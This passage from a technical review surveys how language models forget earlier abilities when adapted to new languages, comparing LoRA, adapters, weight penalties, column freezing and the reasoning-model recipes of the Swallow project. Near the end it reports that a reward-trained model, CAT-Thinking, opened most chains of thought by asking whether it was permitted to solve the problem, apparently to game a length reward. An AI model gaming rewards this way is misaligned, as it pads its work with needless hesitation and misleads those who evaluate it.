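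The forecast may not extend to assistant behaviour. Because of its script, Amharic text should leave far more English tokens unused than Hausa text, so Amharic would be the riskier language by vocabulary deficiency. Yet training on Hausa harmed the OLMo 2 assistants more. Nobody has calculated the deficiency for those runs, so this is only a reason for doubt.

### How the two locations fit together

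A word's logit depends on both the internal vector and the output embedding, so training can lower it through either. Write $\Delta h$ for the change in the vector, which comes from the layers, and $\Delta w$ for the change in the embedding:

$$\Delta z = \Delta h^\top w + h^\top \Delta w + \Delta h^\top \Delta w$$

Ahuja and Blevins studied the first term, and Han and colleagues studied the second. Both results could be true, and the two set-ups differ in ways that would favour the answer each team found.

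One difference is the new training text. Gemma's included English, so few English tokens were absent from it, whereas Han and colleagues' models saw almost nothing but Korean. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned small models on instructions, they found that where forgetting happens depends on the data. With English instructions, raising $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings reduced forgetting by only 6 to 15 percent, while freezing the feed-forward parts of the layers reduced it by 28 to 45 percent. With Korean instructions, raising $\epsilon$ reduced forgetting by 30 to 43 percent.

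The tests also differ. Loss on English text depends on the embedding of every English word, so it should be very sensitive to drift in those embeddings. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank a few options, which it can do even if it now gives thousands of ordinary words too little probability. Ahuja and Blevins didn't test the embeddings.

Changes in the layers alone can hide old abilities, as work on factual recall shows. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts about invented people, then on facts about new people whose answers overlapped with only some of the old ones. Recall of the old facts with no overlap collapsed, partly returned although the model never saw them again, and then slowly declined. In a simplified network, they traced the collapse to a shift of all the internal vectors in one direction,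 towards the answers common in the new data. The network later reversed that shift, but smaller changes specific to each fact accumulated and caused the lasting loss. Korean text also concentrates the correct answers in one part of the vocabulary, so something similar may happen to $h$ during training on Korean, but Palit and colleagues did not study a change of language.

Both sets of experiments leave out the cases developers care about most. Han and colleagues trained on 40 million tokens in their main runs, 1/2,500 of what the first Swallow models received. The benefit did not shrink in longer runs of up to 400 million tokens. They checked ordinary benchmarks only once, after training Pythia 6.9B on mathematics with 1 percent replay. Its average over five English tests fell from 65.9 to 62.7 with normal training and to 65.4 with a raised $\epsilon$. One of the longer runs started from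 an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, but they recorded only its loss. Ahuja and Blevins did not measure instruction following either.

The obvious next experiment is to adapt one assistant to one language four times: normally, with the middle layers frozen, with a higher $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings, and with both changes. Each copy would need tests of English loss, reading comprehension and instruction following. If the two reductions in forgetting added up, forgetting in the middle layers would be largely separate from forgetting in the output embeddings. The result for instruction following is hard to predict. The higher $\epsilon$ might preserve the end-of-answer token, but the model also has to recognise when its answer is complete, which probably depends on the layers.

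## Does updating only part of the weights prevent forgetting?

Updating only part of the weights reduces forgetting but rarely prevents it, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on which weights stay fixed. In the best result so far, a team froze the half of the weights that the model relied on most when reading English instructions. The model learned the new language about as well as it did with a full update, and its scores on four chat and reasoning tests fell by an average of 5.9 percent instead of 34.1 percent. LoRA, the most popular method of this kind, also protects earlier abilities, but often because the model learns less.

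### Why LoRA limits change

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

Here $r$ is the rank, usually between 8 and 64, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and the rank is 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

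The rank limits how many independent input directions the update can affect. The update first multiplies an input vector $x$ by $B$, so if $x$ is orthogonal to all 16 rows of $B$, then $Bx = 0$ and the output doesn't change. At least 4,080 of the 4,096 independent input directions are therefore unaffected. The rank doesn't limit how much the output can change for inputs along the other 16, which is one reason LoRA models can still forget.

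Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured both learning and forgetting in Llama 2 7B. They trained it separately on Python code and mathematical web pages, using up to 20 billion tokens of each. The table compares full updates to LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they tried. The new skill scores come from HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. The earlier abilities scores are averages over three English tests of common sense and school science.

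| Training text | Method | New skill | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Full update | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| Python code | LoRA | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Full update | 29.3 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics | LoRA | 20.3 | 61.6 |

On code, LoRA forgot less than the full update but also learned less, needing 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score the full update reached with 4 billion. On mathematics, it learned much less and prevented almost no forgetting, because the full update had caused little. The mathematical pages were mostly English sentences, so they probably worked as replay.

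Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the weight changes produced by updating all the weights. After only 250 million tokens of code, the rank was already 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA allows, and it kept growing. They recommend LoRA for instruction tuning and advise against it for continual pretraining. They did not test a new natural language.

### Adapters on small amounts of text

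Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had come to nearly the opposite conclusion for new languages in *BLOOM+1*. They added eight languages, including German, Korean and Guarani, to BLOOM, an open model pretrained on 46 languages. Using at most 100,000 text samples per language, they compared updating all the weights with training adapters. They recommend MAD-X adapters, which are small networks inserted into every layer that compress the layer's vector and expand it again. Training changes only these networks.

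Updating all the weights gave the best scores in the new languages for the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million weights. Adapters did better in models with about 3 billion weights or more, although full updates still reached lower perplexity on Russian text. Full updates made models of every size forget English, as measured by a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The amount of text probably explains most of the disagreement. In the code experiments, the gap between ranks became clear only after the first billion tokens, and the BLOOM runs processed about 200 million. With so little text, updating all the weights teaches the model hardly anything that an adapter couldn't, and it already harms the model's existing abilities. Yong and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 100 million tokens to adapt to a new language. With less, the 3-billion-weight BLOOM did worse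 on some Russian and Turkish tests than it had before the additional training.

A developer can also switch off an adapter and get the original model back exactly, an advantage that scores don't measure. Switching it off helps when a whole conversation is in English, but not with translation or a prompt that mixes languages.

Leaving the original weights unchanged doesn't guarantee the original behaviour while an adapter is on. Yong and colleagues trained adapters on raw German text for BLOOMZ, the version of BLOOM tuned to follow task instructions. The smallest BLOOMZ had a median accuracy of about 38.5 percent on a German inference test before this training and scored 33 percent afterwards, which is chance level. BLOOMZ kept its ability when they instead added German adapters trained on the base BLOOM, an approach close to the chat vector method. The experiment is only suggestive, because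 the model was small and started about 5 points above chance.

### LoRA for new languages

Owodunni and Kumar (2025) later tested LoRA on languages more fairly in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 1.2 billion tokens each of Swahili, Galician and Urdu, without replay. The table shows accuracy on XCOPA after the Swahili training. XCOPA is a common-sense test with two options per question, so guessing scores 50.

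| Method | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.0 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| Full update | 72.0 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| First and last layers only | 83.0 | 60.2 | 66.0 |
| LoRA in all layers | 88.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| LoRA in 12 layers (LayRA) | 87.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 |

The model trained with LoRA learned nearly as much Swahili as the fully updated model and lost no English. But its Spanish score fell by 11 points, even though Llama officially supported Spanish. Testing only English would have missed this forgetting.

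LayRA, Owodunni and Kumar's own method, applies LoRA to the first ten and last two layers and freezes the rest. It builds on earlier findings that multilingual models read the input in its own language in the early layers, work in something close to English in the middle, and convert back at the end. On most tests it scored within a point or two of ordinary LoRA, sometimes better and sometimes worse, and overall it both forgot and learned slightly less. Owodunni and Kumar chose the twelve layers by trying different numbers of layers on Swahili, so the choice may not suit other languages. *Which LoRA?* (2026), a study of instruction tuning in several languages, reports a conflicting result.

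LoRA does not compensate for a poor tokenizer. Llama 3.1 splits Urdu script into many small pieces, and the model learned little Urdu by any method. Accuracy on a test of recognising Urdu paraphrases fell from 54.3 to 46.9 after a full update on Urdu text and to 49.4 with LoRA, and barely changed with LayRA.

The largest study of LoRA for languages had the least encouraging results. In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on web text in 96 and then 200 languages at once. They compared plain LoRA with versions that choose among several small LoRA modules for each input, hoping the modules would specialise in different languages. Reading comprehension got worse in all 14 large runs, with a median loss of 1.4 to 3.4 points. Prediction of translated text improved in 13 of them, but only by 0.4 to 1.4 percent.

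Ahuja and Blevins found the same pattern with Gemma. The LoRA losses were smaller, though the two studies used different models and amounts of text. The gains were mostly in languages that Llama had handled worst. Plain LoRA showed the same losses as the more elaborate versions, so Srivastava and colleagues suspect that low-rank training itself causes them, but they trained each configuration only once.

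Whether LoRA forgets less than a full update seems to depend on how much the new task differs from the old ones. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that the two methods caused about equal forgetting when models were fine-tuned to translate. It suggests that translation, which the models already did well, required too small a change for LoRA to help. *LLiMba* (2026), which adapted Qwen2.5 3B to Sardinian, found the usual trade-off between learning and forgetting during instruction tuning, and the size of the trade-off varied among three kinds of LoRA of the same rank. On Basque, Elhady and colleagues found that LoRA preserved in-context learning but hardly raised test scores.

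### Penalising changes to important weights

LoRA restricts every matrix in the same way, whatever the weights in it do. Elastic weight consolidation, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, lets every weight move but charges more for moving the important ones. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

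Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new text, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the starting value of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x;\theta^{\text{old}})}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

$F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability on old data with respect to weight $i$. It is large when a small change to that weight would alter the old predictions a lot. The penalty approximates the loss on the old data by a bowl centred on the old weights, steeper for weights with larger $F_i$.

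The approximation treats each weight separately, and this has a cost. In the two-weight example from the first section, both weights matter equally to the old answer. With $F = 1$ for both and $\lambda = 2$, the total loss is

$$(w_1 - 3)^2 + (w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2$$

and the minimum is at $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$. The new example then gets 2 instead of 3, and the old one gets 3 instead of 2. The weights that fit both examples, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, incur a penalty of 8, because the formula can't register that the two changes cancel out on the old example. Replay finds this solution. A penalty that took account of pairs of weights could find it too, but would need a number for every pair, which is impossible for a model with billions of weights.

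Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied the method to Lithuanian. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, once for each of six penalty strengths from zero to $10^{12}$, and estimated $F$ from the MMLU exam questions. They tested each model on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

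Without a penalty, scores dropped sharply, often below the original model's even in Lithuanian. The penalty prevented the loss on all seven English tests and improved Lithuanian scores on five of the seven. The model kept its arithmetic ability only at penalty strengths above about $10^6$. From $10^9$ upwards, its Lithuanian answers became less natural, as judged by another model trained on Lithuanian, and at $10^{12}$ the model had hardly changed. The useful strengths seem to lie between $10^6$ and $10^9$, but the team tested none in that range.

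These results show that the penalty can work on a language model, but they probably overstate its benefit. The learning rate was four times the one Yamaguchi and colleagues used for their full updates, which may have made the unprotected model perform unusually badly. The team compared the penalty with no other method. They also started from an assistant model, but none of the seven benchmarks tests instruction following or conversation.

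### Source-Shielded Updates

Yamaguchi and colleagues also measure which weights matter for old abilities, but they freeze the important ones outright. Their method, Source-Shielded Updates, starts with 500 samples from the instruction data that the assistant was originally trained on. It runs the model on them and scores every weight by its size times the activity of the input it multiplies:

$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

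$X_j$ contains the values of input $j$ over the samples, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of their squares. The method then sums the scores in each column of the matrix, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains the rest on raw text as usual. The embeddings always stay trainable.

An invented matrix with two outputs and three inputs shows the steps:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -2.0 & 0.3 \\ 1.0 & 0.4 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

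Suppose the English samples contain just two tokens, whose input vectors are (2.4, 0.3, 1.2) and (3.2, 0.4, 1.6).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the input | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Score of the upper weight | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Score of the lower weight | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Column total | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With only three columns, the method freezes just the top one, column 1. Column 2 contains the largest weight, but its input is small for English text. Suppose training on the new language would add 0.1 to every weight. In a full update, both outputs for the first English token would shift by $0.1 \times (2.4 + 0.3 + 1.2) = 0.39$. With column 1 frozen, they would shift by 0.15. For a token in the new language with the input (0.2, 2.0, 1.0), the outputs would shift by 0.32 in a full update and by 0.30 with the column frozen. The model can therefore still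 learn the new language, provided that language uses different inputs from English.

Freezing a column of a weight matrix fixes what one input contributes to every output. (The paper says it leaves one output unchanged, but that would require freezing a row.) Freezing columns preserved instruction following much better than freezing rows or individual weights. After training on Igbo, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant scored 67.0 on IFEval with frozen columns, 54.8 with frozen rows and 45.7 with individually frozen weights, compared with 67.5 before training. This is probably because, when only some weights in a heavily used column are frozen, the rest can still change and disturb the response to English.

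The scoring takes about 95 seconds on one GPU, under 0.3 percent of the training time. It doesn't need the original instruction data. With Alpaca, a public instruction set, the results were within about one point.

### Comparison with rival methods

The team compared the method with full updates and several other methods, using 200 million tokens in each of five languages. HFT freezes half of the weights, choosing whole matrices at random. GMT can change any weight, but at each update it discards the smallest half of the gradients computed on the new text. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others. The table shows results for the smaller OLMo 2 assistant, averaged over the languages. The loss is the average relative drop on IFEval, AlpacaEval, GSM8K and the conversation test MT-Bench.

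| Method | Loss on chat tests | English to target language | Target-language reading | Target-language exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 20.1 | 33.4 | 30.4 |
| Full update | 34.1% | 30.7 | 39.3 | 32.5 |
| GMT | 27.7% | 30.9 | 38.5 | 31.9 |
| Randomly chosen columns frozen | 18.2% | 30.2 | 39.4 | 32.4 |
| HFT | 18.0% | 29.8 | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 9.0% | 19.9 | 31.8 | 29.9 |
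| Source-Shielded Updates | 5.9% | 31.0 | 40.3 | 33.3 |

Freezing a random half of the columns cut the loss nearly in half, and choosing the columns by their use in English removed most of the remaining loss. GMT did worse than random freezing, probably because the weights with the largest gradients on raw text include many that the assistant needs. It also selects different weights as training goes on, so over thousands of steps it can change almost any weight.

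How the method measures importance matters less than which data it uses. Ranking columns by Fisher information, the quantity used in elastic weight consolidation, gave about equally good results on Igbo. Ranking them by weight size alone led to a greater loss than choosing columns at random.

The larger assistant lost 4.7 percent on the chat tests with Source-Shielded Updates and 32.3 percent with a full update. With Source-Shielded Updates, only 1.0 percent of the smaller model's replies to English prompts mixed languages, well below the rates for HFT and GMT. The AlpacaEval score still fell from 32.6 to 27.0.

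AdaLoRA came second on the chat tests but learned almost nothing. This may be partly because Yamaguchi and colleagues used rank 8 and the same learning rate for every method. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of a full update, at least for instruction tuning. Owodunni and Kumar trained a rank-8 LoRA on six times as much text, and it learned Swahili nearly as well as a full update did.

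AdaLoRA also preserves instruction following less well than the English tests suggest. On the format checks for English-to-Hausa translation, the pass rate fell from 76.9 percent to 6.1 percent with AdaLoRA and to 63.4 percent with Source-Shielded Updates. For Igbo, it fell from 79.8 percent to 3.5 percent with AdaLoRA but rose to 90.6 percent with Source-Shielded Updates.

### How much to freeze

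The share of frozen columns sets the balance between old and new abilities. The team varied it from zero to 87.5 percent on Igbo. English chat scores mostly rose with the frozen share, levelling off once it reached about 60 percent. Translation and Igbo exam scores dropped when the share exceeded about 37.5 percent. The team recommends freezing 50 percent for general use, 60 percent or more to protect English, and under 40 percent to favour the new language.

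With only 20 million tokens of Igbo, the advantages were smaller and less uniform:

| Method | Answer quality (AlpacaEval) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | English to Igbo | Igbo reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6 | 79.6 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| Full update | 17.1 | 68.5 | 30.9 | 34.1 |
| AdaLoRA | 30.6 | 75.0 | 16.7 | 27.0 |
| Source-Shielded Updates | 27.9 | 78.3 | 28.9 | 35.7 |

Source-Shielded Updates preserved nearly all of the model's arithmetic ability, but translation was slightly worse than with the full update, and AdaLoRA gave better English answers. The trade-off was similar on the newer OLMo 3. After 200 million tokens of Igbo, its arithmetic score fell from 85.3 to 77.7 with Source-Shielded Updates and to 66.6 with a full update, but the full update scored 3 points higher on Igbo reading and nearly 2 points higher on exam questions.

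Every comparison here comes from the team that designed the method, and they acknowledge two gaps. They did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method, including their own, and they did not compare it with replay or with merging weights. The missing comparison with replay matters more, because Sainz and colleagues kept most of an assistant's arithmetic by mixing English instructions into Basque text, and Source-Shielded Updates needs the same kind of data for its scores. A developer could also combine the two methods, because the frozen columns are fixed before training starts and the rest can then be trained on any mixture of text.

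## Can reasoning models be taught a language without losing their reasoning?

Developers can adapt a reasoning model to a new language and end up with one that reasons well, at least in Japanese. The Swallow Project did this in February 2026 by mixing worked examples of reasoning into the training text and then post-training the models again. The finished models beat the original ones on most Japanese tests. But the published scores don't show how much reasoning ability the models lost while training on the new text, or how much they regained in post-training.

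### How a model stops reasoning

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two special markers and then answers. Web pages contain neither the markers nor a chain of thought, so training on them pushes the model towards answering immediately. In *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, a set of slides on the Swallow recipe, Okazaki reports that plain continual pretraining turns the reasoning models GPT-OSS and Qwen3 back into non-reasoning ones and lowers their scores sharply. The slides give no figures for this.

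Starting from a base model avoids the problem, but OpenAI released only post-trained versions of GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3 32B. Llama 3.3 Swallow also started from an assistant model, but that model did not produce long chains of thought that further training could erase.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also stop a model from reasoning, and researchers have measured this more closely. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate chain of thought. They recorded the share of replies with a complete chain of thought, $v$, and the accuracy of those replies, $a_r$. If the remaining replies have accuracy $a_0$, the overall accuracy is

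$$A = v\,a_r + (1-v)\,a_0$$

Suppose a model gets 90 percent of questions right when it reasons and 50 percent when it doesn't. If it goes from always reasoning to reasoning on a quarter of the questions, its accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, although it reasons as well as before. Twist and colleagues found this pattern in several settings, where $v$ fell sharply and $a_r$ stayed high. However, a model may keep reasoning mainly on the questions it finds easy, which would keep $a_r$ high even if its reasoning got worse.

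*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model trained once on each of 4,480 worked solutions with one trained about eight times on each of 579 solutions. Repetition made the habit of reasoning more fragile under later training on everyday instructions. Yet both models still solved about 95 percent of the test problems when the researchers started the chain of thought for them by opening the reasoning block.

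Two remedies do not require new chains of thought. Twist and colleagues excluded the missing reasoning from the loss, so training no longer rewarded the model for skipping it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes training a model to match the output it produces when shown the supplied answer. Both assume question-and-answer data, so neither applies directly to raw text.

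### GPT-OSS Swallow

The Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) uses replay instead. The team trained both sizes of GPT-OSS on about 400 billion tokens. According to Okazaki, 45 percent was Japanese web text, 20 percent English web text, 20 percent mathematics and code, and 15 percent instructions with reasoning and answers. For the reasoning examples, the team collected user questions and problems in mathematics, science and code, and had GPT-OSS 120B write a chain of thought and an answer for each. The chains of thought are in English even when the question is in Japanese.

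Supervised fine-tuning on 1.1 million examples from the same sources came next. Okazaki reports that it added little, because the model had already trained on this data. Reinforcement learning followed, using only mathematics problems and rewarding only correct final answers.

The models gained a good deal of knowledge about Japan. Scores on JamC-QA, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, rose by 13.0 points for the 20B model and 11.4 for the 120B model. Scores on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose by 23.3 and 15.0 points respectively. The 20B model also gained 4.2 points on the Japanese version of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The clearest loss was on the English GPQA, where the 120B model dropped 8.6 points.

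Some of these tests are small. The AIME set has 60 problems, so the gains amount to 14 and 9 more correct answers. The English GPQA set has 198 questions, so the loss is 17 answers. The team suspects that some of the GPQA loss came from evaluating with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can trap a model in repetition.

The AIME gains are also hard to interpret because the adapted model may have reasoned for longer than the original. Okazaki reports that reinforcement learning made the chains of thought longer, and the team tested both models with GPT-OSS's reasoning effort set to medium. The original might recover part of the difference on high.

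The Swallow Project writes in its model card, *GPT-OSS-Swallow* (2026), that its recipe prevented catastrophic forgetting in mathematics and code. The final scores show only that the finished models are about as good as the originals at these skills or better. The team makes no such claim for some other abilities, which were probably the most exposed to forgetting. It did not train the models to use tools, vary their reasoning effort or handle more than 32,000 tokens, and it warns that they may be unsuitable for these uses. It also did no safety tuning.

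*Jais 3* (2026) adapts K2 Horizon, a post-trained model built to act as an agent, to Arabic. It uses a broader kind of replay that includes records of agents at work as well as chains of thought.

### Qwen3 Swallow, stage by stage

The Swallow team applied a similar recipe to three sizes of Qwen3, with 200 billion tokens of text. For the 8B model, which started from a base checkpoint, it compared scores after each stage:

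| Stage | Where scores rose most |
|---|---|
| Continual pretraining | Almost every test, including knowledge of Japan, translation, competition mathematics and code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | University-level exam questions, science, mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning | Japanese GPQA, AIME, competitive programming |

The base model did not write chains of thought, but the model already did so after continual pretraining, probably because the training text included reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, yet performance in code and science also improved. Translation and knowledge of Japan hardly changed after the first stage.

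The finished model beat Alibaba's Qwen3 8B by 4.6 points on JamC-QA and 3.8 on Japanese GPQA, but its English average was lower. The comparison shows that the team could build a reasoning model from a base model about as well as Alibaba did. It does not measure forgetting, because the base model had not yet learned to produce long chains of thought.

The team had built an earlier version and decided not to release it. When prompted in Japanese, it sometimes did not reason in depth, and some chains of thought never reached the closing marker. The team doesn't say what caused these faults, but members of the project produced both in a separate experiment. In *蒸留による日英推論型大規模言語モデル構築戦略の探索*, 水木, 藤井 and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen3 8B base model on about 52 billion tokens of text with no chains of thought, then tried ten ways of fine-tuning it to reason. The table shows three of them, each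 using 500,000 English problems in mathematics, science and code, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The last column is the share of Japanese GPQA questions on which the model never closed its chain of thought.

| Fine-tuning data | Japanese mathematics | Japanese GPQA | English AIME | Unfinished reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 37.5 | 15.0 | |
| English problems | 64.5 | 31.7 | 50.5 | 67.2% |
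| The same, plus 100,000 Japanese chats with reasoning | 81.2 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 16.3% |
| The same, plus 100,000 Japanese chats without reasoning | 68.6 | 37.3 | 52.5 | 0% |

Japanese chats without reasoning taught the model to answer Japanese questions directly, even in mathematics and science. The 0 percent rate of unfinished chains of thought in the last row is therefore a bad sign, since a model that doesn't start a chain of thought can't leave one unfinished. Its reasoning in English was unaffected, as the AIME column shows. A developer who reuses an old Japanese instruction dataset could therefore switch off reasoning for the users the model is meant to serve, and English tests would not detect it.

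Shorter chains of thought worked better in Japanese. The English examples written by GPT-OSS averaged 2,300 tokens, compared with 9,300 for those written by DeepSeek-R1. After fine-tuning on the GPT-OSS examples, with no Japanese fine-tuning data, the model scored 42.6 on Japanese GPQA and left 2.9 percent of its answers unfinished. So reasoning learned in English carries over to Japanese questions. However, the shorter examples lowered the model's AIME score from 50.5 to 37.9.

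Fine-tuning also undid some of the gains from training on Japanese text. The score for translation into Japanese fell from 23.6 to between 16.0 and 21.8 in all ten variants, and JamC-QA scores fell in nine. In Qwen3 Swallow, which was trained on reasoning examples during continual pretraining, these scores stayed about level.

Adding the reasoning examples during pretraining also seems to make the model more stable. Okazaki reports that when the team added them only during fine-tuning, the model repeated the same thoughts without ever answering on 10 to 40 percent of AIME problems. Mixing them into the pretraining text reduced these failures, and the improvement lasted through fine-tuning. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on models for Southeast Asian languages, describes a similar data mix of chains of thought, mathematics and code instead of mostly generic web text.

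### A base start and a post-trained start

The two larger Qwen3 Swallow models, 30B-A3B and 32B, have about the same number of weights but started from different points.

| | 30B-A3B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Post-trained model |
| Japanese average | 0.591 | 0.609 |
| English average | 0.732 | 0.792 |
| Change in knowledge of Japan (JamC-QA) | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| Change in translation into Japanese | +7.3 | +2.6 |
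| Change in GPQA | +3.8 | +3.6 |

The 32B model beat the original Qwen3 on many English tasks, but the 30B model scored below its baseline on many of them and on average. This agrees with the Basque experiments of Sainz and colleagues, in which the instruction-tuned model was also the better starting point.

The comparison between the 30B and 32B models is only suggestive, because their architectures differ. The 30B model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many small subnetworks and sends each token to a few of them. It uses only 3.3 billion of its weights on any one token, while the 32B model uses all of its weights. That difference alone could explain the English gap. The team also had to train the 30B model to reason from scratch, whereas Alibaba had already trained the 32B model to reason.

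Continual pretraining may also change how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to its experts. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, found that the last layers of the 30B base model sent Japanese tokens to a narrow set of experts. Continual pretraining spread these tokens more widely, and the number of experts that favoured either Japanese or English fell from 61 to 43 out of 128.

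Bar Joseph and colleagues also tested the 30B Swallow model after continual pretraining but before any fine-tuning. Compared with the base model, its score rose from 45.5 to 51.8 on JamC-QA and from 17.7 to 24.0 on translation into Japanese, but fell from 88 to 84 on HellaSwag, an English common-sense test. None of their seven tests for this model needs a long chain of thought, so the results show some forgetting in English but not whether the model's reasoning changed.

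The 32B model does less well in outside tests than the Swallow averages suggest. On the English versions of the planning problems that Jinnai collected, the model scored 13.7 points below Qwen3 32B on average, though it scored 16.1 points higher on the hardest set. As with the Japanese versions, part of the gap may have little to do with mathematics.

### Reasoning in Japanese

A model that answers well in Japanese may still reason in English, which makes its chain of thought harder for Japanese users to check. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (July 2026), Jinnai tried to train the finished 8B Swallow model to reason in Japanese. He first fine-tuned it briefly on translated chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning with a sum of separate rewards for using the right format, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. A final stage required both a correct answer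 and precise formatting.

The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, included some Japanese in its chain of thought on every question in eight tests, including tests with English questions. Jinnai then gave Qwen3 8B the same fine-tuning and first stage of reinforcement learning. Only 6 of 192 chains of thought contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the number was the same after 15,000, whereas the Swallow model had switched within a few hundred steps. Without the language reward, Swallow's chains of thought contained Japanese on 73 percent of Japanese GPQA questions and none of the English ones. Jinnai concludes that a model needs both Japanese continual pretraining and a language reward.

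The evidence for the language reward is stronger than the evidence for continual pretraining. Jinnai describes Swallow 8B as Qwen3 8B trained further, but the Swallow team started from the base model and did its own post-training, so the two models differ in every stage after the base. In an early trial, the finished Swallow model also fitted Japanese reasoning examples better than the Swallow checkpoint from just after continual pretraining, which suggests the later stages helped.

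CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, was competitive on most English tests but trailed on Japanese science and mathematics. It also scored below Swallow on tests of Japanese moral judgement (86.7 to 88.3) and cultural bias (85.8 to 97.9). Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics and code made the model forget social judgement. The limit of 4,096 tokens per reply probably favoured CAT-Thinking, whose chains of thought are short, over Qwen3.

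The rewards also led CAT-Thinking to begin nearly 85 percent of its chains of thought with the question of whether it is permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai thinks the model had found an easy way to reach the minimum length that earned a reward.

### How much came back

Work on Cantonese gives the clearest account of how reasoning is lost and recovered. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) trained models on under a billion tokens of raw text and then merged in a chat vector, which restored instruction following but left the language of the reasoning unchanged. When the models were fine-tuned to reason in Cantonese, the 30B model's chains of thought shrank to a tenth of their length and benchmark scores fell, so the loss came from fine-tuning rather than from the raw text. Preference training fixed a fault in the 8B model's reasoning block and recovered part of the drop in scores. Reinforcement learning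 with a reward for language and script then brought the 30B model to within 1.2 points of the merged model, on average.

When a model's score drops but recovers quickly, the model may not have lost any ability. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), models fine-tuned on a mixture of texts with and without chains of thought had the lowest accuracy before reinforcement learning and the highest after it. The paper attributes the early drop to confusion between the two formats, which disappeared as training went on.

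Okazaki's analysis of Qwen3 Swallow 8B points the same way. The team let the model try each problem $k$ times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If reinforcement learning raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the gap between the models before and after training is 30 points with one attempt but about 11 with ten, because even the weaker model then succeeds 89 percent of the time. The team found that this gap did shrink as $k$ grew. Okazaki concludes that reinforcement learning makes right answers more frequent but doesn't let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. If so, it should be good at restoring a habit that continual pretraining has weakened, but poor at replacing knowledge that continual pretraining has erased.

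Nobody outside the GPT-OSS Swallow team can tell how much reasoning ability the models lost in continual pretraining and how much later training restored. The team released the models after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but not after continual pretraining. It said in the model card that it would publish a technical paper with training details in March 2026. There is also no comparison with a GPT-OSS model given the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no continual pretraining on Japanese text. If those two steps alone had raised the 20B model's AIME score by 30 points, the 23.3-point gain would mean that continual pretraining had lowered the score by about 7.

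Qwen3 Swallow 32B is easier to study because it started from a reasoning model that anyone can download, and the team also offers its checkpoints from before fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. Running AIME and GPQA on the original model and each later checkpoint, randomly sampling several answers per question, would show how far reasoning fell after 200 billion tokens of continual pretraining and which stage restored it.
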